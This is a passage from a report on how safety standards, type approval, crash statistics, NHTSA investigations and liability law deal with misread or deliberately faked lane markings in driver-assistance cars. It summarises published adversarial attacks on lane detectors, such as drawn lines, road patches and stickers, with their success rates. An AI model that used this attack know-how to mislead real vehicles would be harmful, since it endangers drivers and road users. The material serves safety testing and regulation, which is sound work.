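Arguably, none of these documents covers a false line. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because nothing in the car has failed. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a safety engineer can pass a deliberate attack to the security team. That team works with ISO/SAE 21434, which covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a vehicle's data and components. A false line compromises none of these in the usual sense, because the camera records the road accurately and nobody tampers with the data afterwards. Regulation 155 likewise defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and paint on asphalt is not clearly such a threat, so the security team can pass the problem back to the safety engineer.

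ISO 21448 can also be read as covering deliberate manipulation. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario that expose a weakness in the system. A white strip triggers the same error whether a road crew left it by mistake or someone laid it to cause a crash. The standard's scope also includes the effects of a car's surroundings, including roads and weather.

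The security threats listed in Regulation 155 include false satellite navigation signals, which reach an unaltered receiver from outside the car, much as a false line reaches an unaltered camera. The regulation also requires makers to assess "any other relevant risk". In the United States, NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance goes further by naming altered road signs as a form of sensor manipulation that makers should consider.

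Safety testing under ISO 21448 is more likely to cover false lines than printed patches. Engineers who apply the standard sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazards and search for unknown ones by driving and simulating a wide range of conditions. This search should turn up tar seams, old lines and strips of sunlight, and a car that copes with those will cope with many false lines. But the search would almost never turn up a patch whose pattern someone computed to fool one particular network. To find such patches, engineers have to attack the model deliberately, which is security work.

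Even under the broad reading, a maker may decide to do nothing. ISO/SAE 21434 suggests rating an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. A white-box road patch takes enough work to get a low rating, and the maker could then accept the risk and record its reasons. Stickers at an intersection take far less effort once someone has found a position that works. The gap is therefore less in the documents' wording than in what they require in practice, since none of them prescribes a test on a manipulated road.

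### What approval requires

The rules for approving a car differ in who checks it and in what the checker has to look at.

| Rules | Who checks before sale | Lost markings | Markings altered to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 79 (steering) | An approval authority | The system must inform the driver when it is unavailable | No test |
| UN Regulation 171 (driver control assistance) | An approval authority | The system must detect the limits its maker has declared and inform the driver | No test |
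| China's standard for combined driver assistance | An authority, using test results | In the 2025 draft, the system must recognise whether its design conditions hold | A separate standard covers cybersecurity, mainly connections, updates and data |
| United States | The maker itself | No federal requirement | No federal requirement |

Regulation 79 requires a lane centering system to be tested on a dry, flat track with markings in good condition and a lane at least 3.5 m wide. The car goes round a bend with the driver's hands off the wheel and must not cross a line. The manufacturer shows through documents that the system also works with other countries' marking styles. A pass therefore establishes that the steering works in conditions where the camera can easily detect the lines.

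Regulation 171 has been in force since September 2024 and covers more capable Level 2 systems. It relies less on a fixed set of track tests. The maker declares what the system can do and where. The authority then audits the safety case and tests a sample of the system's behaviour on tracks and public roads. Amendments have since allowed hands-free driving on highways and manoeuvres that the system starts itself, but they have not added a test of misleading markings.

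Both regulations address lost markings by requiring the system to detect the loss and warn the driver. This works when paint is too worn for the detector to find, but not when the detector identifies a wrong line with high confidence.

China's mandatory standard covers systems that keep a car in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. The draft the government published in 2025 focused heavily on monitoring the driver's hands and eyes. Such monitoring protects against a false line only if an attentive driver can react in time.

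The United States has no federal standard for lane centering, so manufacturers can self-certify their cars without testing it. The regulator can investigate and order a recall once the cars are on the road.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The most thorough recent assessment that has been publicly described is of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on April 10, 2026, the first approval by a European country (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026). Electrek reports that Tesla documented more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and an exemption in EU law for new technology. To get such an exemption, a maker must explain why its technology doesn't fit the existing rules and show with test results that it is at least as safe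 as those rules require.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW made over 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also checked Tesla's statistics and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW went far beyond the track test in Regulation 79 and did not simply trust the maker's figures, which regulators are often accused of doing.

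The published explanation mentions no test with altered markings, and ordinary driving is a poor substitute for one. Suppose one trip in a million crosses a manipulated road, the same invented rate used earlier for false alarms. At 15 km per trip, 1.8 million km of driving is 120,000 trips, which would give about a 12% chance of meeting even one such road.

RDW compared test cars using the new system with recent Teslas that didn't have it. This is a sensible way to check whether a new system makes driving more dangerous, but if both groups of cars were equally easy to mislead with a false line, the comparison wouldn't reveal that weakness.

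RDW has since reported that nearly 40,000 cars drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". With no incidents over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million km, at 95% confidence. In rich countries, fatal crashes typically happen less than once per 100 million km, so 24 million km is too short a distance to show whether the system makes them more or less common. RDW's wording became more cautious over the same period. In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly, but in its later explanation RDW called it "at least as safe".

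The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, and extending it to the whole EU requires a majority vote of the member states. In June, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, so part of the assessment takes place after sale.

### Measuring where the car goes

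A test for misleading markings should measure how far and how fast the car strays with the whole system running. The usual benchmark for lane detectors scores single images, and two studies show that these scores can be misleading.

In 2021, Sato and Chen connected one lane detector from each of the four main families to OpenPilot's steering software and simulated drives on 20 recorded stretches of highway. They counted the car as off course if it moved more than 0.735 m sideways, the distance to a highway lane line, within 2.5 seconds.

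| Detector family | Points placed correctly despite a drawn line | Off course on the unaltered road | Off course with a drawn line | Off course with a white-box patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor-based | 78% | 20% | 95% | 98% |
| Segmentation | 72% | 30% | 70% | 98% |
| Row-wise classification | 58% | 25% | 93% | 90% |
| Curve fitting | 68% | 5% | 48% | 78% |

The anchor-based detector had the best accuracy with a drawn line but sent the car off course most often. The curve-fitting detector had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images but kept the car on course most often. Its bias toward straight lines probably helped, since highways are mostly straight, but it could do harm on a winding road.

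These figures have two weaknesses. The accuracy scores and the drives come from different sets of images, taken with different cameras, so the change of camera may explain some of the mismatch. The cars also go off course in up to 30% of drives on an unaltered road, which makes them an unreliable baseline for measuring attacks.

The 2022 study removed the first problem. Sato and Chen marked the true lane lines in 100 one-second clips of real driving, so that they could measure accuracy and driving on the same images. Their main measure is the largest distance between the car and the middle of its lane:

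deviation = max over t of |L(t) − C(t)|

L(t) is the car's sideways position at time t, C(t) is that of the lane centre, and t covers one second, or 20 images.

Without an attack, the cars strayed by almost the same average distance with all four detectors, 0.18 to 0.21 m, although the detectors' accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%. With a road patch, the segmentation detector was the most accurate, at 68%, but its car strayed 0.48 m on average. The car with the curve-fitting detector strayed less, 0.38 m, although that detector was only 59% accurate.

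Sato and Chen also calculated the correlation between accuracy and deviation across clips. On unaltered roads, it was between −0.57 and −0.65. Because deviation is an error, a negative correlation means that the car tended to stay closer to the middle of the lane in clips where the detector scored higher, as it should if the benchmark is useful. Sato and Chen seem to have read the correlation backwards when they used it to conclude that better benchmark scores may have made driving worse.

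The main evidence against the benchmark comes from the results under attack, where the correlation between how accurately a detector placed the lines and how far the car strayed was between −0.27 and 0.08. Accuracy was therefore almost useless for predicting how far the car would stray. A maker can reasonably use it to track progress on ordinary roads, but not to show that a system resists manipulation.

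Extra training can make a detector more accurate on unaltered roads but less accurate under attack. When Sato and Chen trained the detectors further on images from the same camera as the drives, the curve-fitting detector's average deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 m on unaltered roads but rose from 0.38 to 0.54 m under attack. A test that covered only normal driving would have shown only the improvement.

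Simulating a full drive for every image is too slow during training, so Sato and Chen designed a faster measure. The software processes one image and moves the simulated car accordingly. For the rest of a short period, the car steers by the true lane, and the software records how far the car strays. Under attack, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the deviation in full drives. Measuring the detector's error in metres on the road gave an average correlation of only 0.29, because errors far ahead dominate the result but hardly affect the steering.

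### Setting a pass mark for attacks

A regulator testing cars against manipulated roads could start from the limit Sato and Chen used, a sideways drift of 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds. Because the limit concerns the car's movement on the road, the test can be applied to any system, including an end-to-end model that doesn't output lane lines.

The distance limit would need to depend on the width of the lane, and the test would also need to record sideways speed. A car that has moved 0.70 m when the time runs out passes, even if it is moving sideways at 2 m/s and will touch the line a few hundredths of a second later.

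The time limit determines how long drivers have to react before the car reaches the line. Regulators couldn't give them 2.5 seconds through steering limits alone, because even the lowest maximum that Regulation 79 lets a manufacturer choose at highway speeds gives only about 1.8 seconds. The system would have to resist the false marking or detect it.

Choosing which attacks to include is harder. No system can resist every possible pattern, so a rule that required it would ban lane centering. A workable rule could specify how much attacker effort a car must withstand, rated much as in ISO/SAE 21434. Cars should have to pass tests with plain tape, old lines and strips of light, because these cost little to produce and similar patterns occur by accident. For computed patches, regulators could at first require makers to attack their own systems and report the results, because makers have the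 access that a white-box attack needs and outside laboratories usually don't.

This choice can determine whether a system passes, as results for OpenPilot 0.7.0 show. If the rule allowed the car to leave its lane in at most 5% of runs, the system would pass with plain lines up to 12 m long (2.5%) but fail with lines up to 36 m long (54%) or a 12 m patch (66%), based on the attack success rates that Sato and colleagues measured.

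The number of runs also matters. If a car leaves its lane in 2 of 80 runs, the true rate could still be about 8%. If it never leaves its lane in 60 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate for that kind of attack is below about 5%.

Testers should also try patterns designed for other systems. In the 2021 study, a car using the curve-fitting detector went off course in 48% of scenarios when the search program had optimised the lines against that detector, but in 90% when it had optimised them against the anchor-based detector. The program had apparently failed to find the curve-fitting detector's worst weakness, so a test based on that search alone would have made the detector look much safer than it was.

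White-box patches made for one of the four detectors also worked on the others in 48% to 95% of scenarios. Transfer rates can therefore exceed the 63% average between OpenPilot versions, but all four detectors were trained on the same images, and cars from different makers may have less in common.

Finally, regulators would have to vary the patterns each year. If they published a fixed set, makers could train their detectors on those patterns and pass without making the cars much harder to mislead.

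## What crash records show, and how faults are found after sale

RDW's assessment of Tesla's system used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. About 44,000 ordinary cars, each driven 15,000 km a year, cover that distance in a day. Crash records from millions of cars can therefore reveal effects far too small to detect in a test before sale. It is hard to tell how much of a difference in crashes comes from the system, and how much from the people who buy it and the roads they use.

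### Warnings and lane keeping assistance

The largest set of crash records belongs to PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US regulator. Nine carmakers supplied equipment lists for 98 million US vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) matched these lists with police reports from 16 states, producing 7.7 million records, each of a listed vehicle in a crash.

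The records don't include how far each car had travelled. PARTS instead counted how often another vehicle had hit cars of each group from behind. Lane assistance can't prevent such crashes, and cars that spend more time on the road have more of them, so they are a rough substitute for distance. The estimate compares two ratios:

reduction = 1 − (D₁ / R₁) / (D₀ / R₀)

D is the number of single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road, and R is the number of cars struck from behind. The subscript 1 stands for cars with the function, and 0 for cars without any lane function.

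Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance, but no lane centering, had 31,408 road departures and 202,283 impacts from behind, a ratio of 0.155. Cars without any lane function had 133,761 road departures and 586,899 impacts from behind, a ratio of 0.228. The raw ratio was therefore 32% lower for the cars with the lane functions. After PARTS adjusted for other differences, such as model year, driver age and speed limit, the reduction was 5%.

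Most of the raw difference was therefore due to confounding, which occurs when two groups also differ in something else that affects crashes. For example, cars with lane assistance are newer on average. The adjustment removed 27 percentage points, so if it was a fifth too small or too large, the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives separate estimates, by severity, of the reduction in road-departure crashes. The table shows them with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

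| Equipment | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centering | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Steering assistance seems to prevent a small share of these crashes. The estimates in the last two rows overlap almost completely for all crashes and for injury crashes, so there is little evidence that lane centering prevents crashes that lane keeping assistance would not. For comparison, PARTS found that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead.

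PARTS had data only on which functions each car had when it left the factory, not on whether the driver had them turned on. IIHS research suggests that only about half of drivers keep lane keeping assistance on. If those drivers otherwise drive much like the ones who turn it off, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who use it.

PARTS found no significant difference in crash reduction between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023. *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) reports that PARTS's first study, in 2022, put the reduction from lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance at 8%. The later study put it at 5%, but it covered 75 more models and three more states, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the systems got worse.

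Using impacts from behind as a substitute for distance driven works better for some types of crash than for others. NHTSA reports that emergency braking showed a 50% reduction when checked with real mileage data, close to the 48% found with this method. The method is less suited to crashes in which cars leave the road, because these tend to happen in rural areas with high speed limits, where cars are less likely to be hit from behind.

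An older study found a larger benefit from lane departure warning. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars with and without it in 25 US states from 2009 to 2015. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with the warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. PARTS left out crashes between two vehicles because it couldn't tell which one had left its lane, which may explain part of the gap between Cicchino's 11% and PARTS's 2%.

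Confounding mattered in the older study too. According to Automotive Fleet's *How Lane Departure Warning Works*, a simpler analysis that ignored driver demographics put the overall reduction at 18% instead of 11%. It also found an 86% drop in fatal crashes, but that figure deserves little weight because there were too few fatal crashes to control for demographics.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for conditions in which lane assistance may fall short. Among 78,607 road-departure crashes, cars with all three lane functions were over-represented in those involving drivers aged 65 or older and in those on roads with three lanes or with five or more. PARTS treats this as a lead for further research, not a measure of effectiveness. Complicated markings on wide roads could be one cause, but the crash data don't describe the markings.

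### Partial automation

Crash records offer much weaker support for systems that steer and control speed together. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It used police reports from 17 states and estimated each group's mileage from odometer readings. It focused on limited-access roads such as interstates, where drivers use these systems most.

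Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where partial automation hardly operates and so should prevent few crashes. If cars with the system also crash less there, something other than the system is probably responsible. The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the corresponding crash avoidance feature, which is lane keeping assistance for lane departures and emergency braking for rear-end crashes.

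| Crash type and road | Nissan Rogue | BMW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane departure, limited-access roads | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) |
| Lane departure, limited-access roads at night | 43% lower (65% to 6% lower) | No significant difference |
| Lane departure, slow roads | 31% lower (49% to 7% lower) | No significant difference |
| Rear-end, limited-access roads | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | Not studied |
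| Rear-end, slow roads | 43% lower (59% to 20% lower) | Not studied |

Factors other than partial automation may explain at least part of the first Nissan result, a quarter fewer lane departures. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, and larger in the dark than in daylight. Cicchino suspects that some of the Rogues with the system had better headlights, and that people who paid extra for it may drive differently.

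Cicchino summarises a 2021 analysis of insurance claims for the same vehicles by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and partial automation brought no further reduction. For the BMWs, the reduction was 13% with collision warning and emergency braking and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no further reduction. BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of emergency braking, which may explain their larger reduction.

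These studies don't rule out a benefit from partial automation. The systems were early designs, and the main Nissan comparison included only 69 lane departures in cars with partial automation. The BMW result is compatible with anything from a third fewer lane departures to a sixth more. However, even a perfect system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were unintentional lane departures or rear-end crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, it could address about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking and lane keeping assistance already prevent some of those.

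Many drivers use it much less than that. In one study that Cicchino cites, Super Cruise had never been used in 28% of the General Motors vehicles equipped with it. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

### Miles per crash

Tesla has published crash rates with Autopilot on and off. Such comparisons are weak because drivers use these systems mainly where crashes are rare. By Cicchino's figures, interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. The number of crashes per mile, relative to the national average, was therefore:

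interstates: 10 / 26 = 0.38

other roads: 90 / 74 = 1.22

A system that ran only on interstates would cover 3.2 times as many miles per crash as cars on other roads, even if it had no effect on crashes. Cicchino cites Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's crash rates for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap between them than Tesla had reported. Drivers also use these systems less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so even a comparison limited to freeways can make a system look safer than it is.

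### How many altered roads would cancel the benefit

If a system prevents some crashes, one can calculate how many encounters with altered roads would cancel that benefit. Suppose it prevents b crashes per billion km driven with it on, and a share p of encounters ends in a crash. An encounter means that a car crosses an altered stretch of road with the system on. The benefit disappears when the number of encounters per billion km reaches:

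n = b / p

In an invented example, cars without lane assistance have 200 road-departure crashes per billion km and the system prevents 5% of them, so b is 10. The value of p depends on how many cars the pattern misleads, how many of their drivers correct the steering too late, and how many of those cars then hit something.

| Cars misled | Drivers too late | Cars that then hit something | p | Break-even encounters per billion km |
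| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 20 |

On the busy road imagined earlier, 300 of the 15,000 cars that pass each day have lane centering on, so a pattern left there for a day causes 300 encounters. If people drive 100 billion km a year with the system on, reaching break-even would take 333 such days a year in the first row, 33 in the second and about seven in the third.

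This calculation treats all crashes as equally harmful. An attacker can choose a place with oncoming traffic or a concrete barrier, so crashes from attacks may be worse than those the system prevents. If they are three times as harmful, a third as many encounters with attacks would cancel the system's safety benefit.

The calculation also depends on which function prevents the crashes. The 5% comes from cars with warning and lane keeping assistance, whereas the attacks mostly target lane centering. If lane centering prevents no additional crashes, its b is zero, and every crash an attack causes adds to the total. A driver who switched off lane centering but left lane keeping assistance on would then keep the benefit and avoid much of the risk.

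The crash records already include any crashes caused by misread tar seams and worn lines, as well as any caused by attacks in those years. The measured benefit already accounts for these crashes, so the calculation doesn't need a separate term for misreadings, and the break-even figure applies only to attacks beyond those that took place in that period.

### What the absence of known attacks can show

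The studies of these attacks report no confirmed case in which someone misled an ordinary driver's car. How reassuring that is depends on how much people have driven and how many attacks would come to light. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate of a per billion km, and investigators recognise a share q of them, the probability of recognising none in N billion km is:

P(0) = e^(−aqN)

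This falls to 5% when aqN is about 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore no higher than:

a = 3 / (qN)

Suppose people have driven 100 billion km with lane centering on, and each attack lasts a day and causes 300 encounters.

| Share of attacks recognised | Highest plausible rate per billion km | Encounters per billion km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.03 attacks | 9 |
| 10% | 0.3 attacks | 90 |
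| 1% | 3 attacks | 900 |

If investigators recognised every attack, there would be at most 9 encounters per billion km, which is below all three break-even values. If they recognised 1% of attacks, there could be as many as 900, which is above two of those values.

However, a very dangerous attack is unlikely to go unrecognised. If half of the 300 encounters ended in a crash, there would be 150 crashes in one place in a day. At a crash rate of 1%, there would be three, and each could look like the fault of an inattentive driver. At that rate, 1,000 encounters per billion km would cancel the benefit, so on these assumptions past attacks have probably not done so. This conclusion does not extend to a function with no measurable benefit.

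It also can't predict future attacks, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Someone might publish a pattern that works on a popular system, and others could copy it within days. The distance people drove before then wouldn't show how often attackers would use the pattern. Attackers can also adapt to each new defence, unlike tar seams, which don't change in response to software updates.

### How faults surface in the United States

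NHTSA learns of possible defects from several sources. A standing order requires makers to report certain crashes involving driving automation, owners send complaints, and journalists report incidents. Anyone can also file a petition. The agency then proceeds in stages, which Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA looks into whether there may be a safety defect.
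2. If it finds enough to suggest that the problem is real and significant, it starts an engineering analysis.
3. It then closes the case or seeks a recall. For a fault in software, the recall can be an update that cars download.

NHTSA first examined Autopilot in June 2016, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. In 2021 it opened another investigation after crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars. The recall was a software update that added alerts and checks to keep drivers attentive, and was not meant to improve the car's perception of the road. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the 2021 investigation and opened a new one into whether the update was good enough, partly because updated cars had crashed.

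Two further investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The first, EA26002, is about poor visibility. NHTSA opened it as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of them, a Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

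NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras can't see properly and alerts the driver early enough. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, with six more crashes under review. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The case was still open on July 2, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

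This case doesn't directly concern lane detection, but software that fails to detect glare or fog, which degrade the whole image, is unlikely to detect that a lane line is false when the image is clear.

The second investigation, PE25012, is about traffic violations. When it opened in October 2025, NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). Besides cars that ran red lights, NHTSA is examining how well the software detects and responds to lane markings. The Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* reproduces the agency's summary, which lists 18 complaints and four other reports of Teslas that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road.

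NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, dated December 3, 2025. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that the agency had 62 complaints by then and later moved Tesla's deadline from January 19 to February 23, 2026. NHTSA has not announced a recall in either case.

The two investigations began with different evidence. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 44 owner complaints behind the case on traffic violations. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists none for the visibility case, which rests on crash reports and media coverage. A likely reason is that drivers can easily tell when the car runs a red light, but not when its cameras have stopped working properly. Drivers whose car follows a false line may not know what to complain about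 either.

### The argument over waiting for harm

In its report on the Mountain View crash, the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it essentially relied on waiting for problems to occur. Two similar crashes best illustrate this criticism. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a road in Williston, Florida, that the system was not designed for. The NTSB then asked NHTSA to verify that makers prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems outside the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for this and would act if it found a pattern of defects. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that earlier action by NHTSA might have prevented that crash.

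The US Department of Transportation argued in its defence that voluntary guidance is better than regulations that could stifle innovation. The argument has some merit, because if regulators had written a detailed rule on detecting lane lines in 2017, it would fit today's end-to-end models badly. Regulators can order recalls for any unreasonable risk to safety, including risks that nobody had thought of when the car went on sale.

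The law doesn't require NHTSA to wait for injuries before acting. In its enforcement guidance, NHTSA calls for a forward-looking analysis and warns that a system may be defective if it doesn't allow for a foreseeably distracted driver. There is also a precedent in computer security. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although the company knew of no malicious attack.

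The NTSB's criticism therefore applies more to how NHTSA uses its powers than to the powers themselves. In the visibility case, 17 months passed between the preliminary evaluation and the engineering analysis, while the number of known incidents rose from four to nine. That pace may be reasonable for a fault that causes a few crashes a year, but it is far too slow for a pattern that someone puts on a road for a day.

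### Whether anyone would recognise an attack

To recognise an attack, investigators would need to know how the road looked to the camera just before the crash. Most cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The NTSB reported in 2020 that the federal rule required only 15 data items, and that most recorders did not show whether a Level 2 system was on. Tesla's separate logs contained much more, but other makers' records varied widely, and no commercial tool could read them.

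The reason Autopilot steered left at Mountain View could not be determined even from Tesla's logs. Stored camera images would help most, especially after an attack with projected light or sunlight, which leaves no trace on the road. In 2017, the NTSB asked for a standard set of data on driving automation. NHTSA preferred to rely on voluntary standards until the industry agreed on what to record.

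Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility case were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with federal crash records. Redaction may be justified to protect trade secrets and drivers' privacy, but it also prevents security researchers from looking for signs of an attack. NHTSA may also be missing cases, since Tesla has acknowledged that limits in its data may have led to underreporting.

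Repeated errors in one place are easier to spot. In the traffic violations case, NHTSA learned through work with Maryland's transportation authority and state police that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. An attack would also produce a cluster of errors, but only while the pattern stayed on the road.

Makers are in the best position to find such clusters quickly, because their cars can record steering corrections that never lead to a crash. If a pattern misled 100 cars a day at one spot, a sudden rise in drivers grabbing the wheel there would stand out within hours. The same search could find places where cars steer wrong without any tampering, such as the spot where Walter Huang's car had done so twice before his fatal crash. While investigating that crash, the NTSB asked Tesla for any analysis of how drivers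 behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had none and relied on engineering experience, complaints and reviews of incidents.

Researchers can also report a weakness before anyone exploits it, as Sato and colleagues did when they warned companies about their road-patch attack, but outsiders may never learn how the companies responded. Tesla fixed the main flaw behind the Tencent team's break-in but dismissed the team's sticker attack. Engineers can remove the specific cause of a break-in and test that it is gone, but no single correction stops a camera from accepting a false line, so a maker has less reason to promise a fix.

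A researcher who gets no useful answer can petition NHTSA. On September 23, 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis broke speed limits in school zones. The evidence was three video links, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), and the agency opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition. A video of a production car following a strip of tape out of its lane would be enough to start the same process.

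## Who should bear responsibility when a misread marking causes a crash

After a crash, people ask who did wrong, who has to pay and who should have prevented it, and the answers are often different. Someone who tapes a false line across a bend deserves most of the blame but will probably never pay for the injuries. An insurer pays without having done anything wrong, and a road crew should remove the tape even though it didn't put it there.

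### The driver

At Level 2, the person behind the wheel is legally the driver, and prosecutors have brought charges on that basis. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. Its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, later pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation.

There are good reasons to hold the driver responsible. The driver decides whether to switch the system on and is the only person who can act in the seconds before a crash. If responsibility moved to the maker whenever the system was on, drivers would have less reason to watch the road.

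A car can leave its lane about a second after misreading a marking, and few people can correct the steering that fast, so it makes little sense to blame drivers for failing to. It is fair to blame them for earlier choices, such as picking up a phone or using the system where it has already gone wrong. By that standard, Walter Huang shared the blame for the Mountain View crash, because he knew the system had gone wrong there before and was probably distracted by a game. A driver who was watching the road when the car swerved toward a strip of tape would deserve very little blame.

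In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it or the road in order to step in. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that driver assistance systems that allow hands off the wheel but require eyes on the road don't meet this test.

When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for its driving. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, insurers compensate victims under a 2018 law, and those victims can include the user-in-charge.

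If tape on the road misled a driver assistance system and caused a crash, the driver could face prosecution for careless driving and might have to sue the maker over their own injuries. If the same tape misled an authorised self-driving car, the user-in-charge would normally face no charge and could claim from the insurer. In 2025, the British government was aiming to have the whole scheme for self-driving cars running in the second half of 2027.

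### What a victim has to prove in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's rules, which resemble those of many other states. A plaintiff can show that a design is defective in either of two ways:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or in a use the maker could foresee.
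- Under the risk-utility test, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

The plaintiff also needs expert testimony that the defect was probably a substantial cause of the injury. The defect doesn't have to be the only or main cause.

A car that follows a strip of tape off the road may well fail the consumer-expectation test. The risk-utility test is harder for the plaintiff because it requires naming a better design. Researchers have published defences against false lines, but a maker's lawyers would point out that no one knows how often these defences raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

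Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. The manual for the 2019 Tesla Model S told drivers to "never depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path", which covers a misread marking almost exactly. In Florida, a maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and a driver who never read an inadequate warning usually can't blame it for the crash. However, knowing the warning gives a driver no extra time to react, so even a good warning does little to prevent this kind of crash.

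### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida court set out these rules in a case about a crash near Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road, although the manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound an alert.

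The plaintiffs' experts argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, as General Motors did with Super Cruise. They also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often restored it by shifting into park and back into drive.

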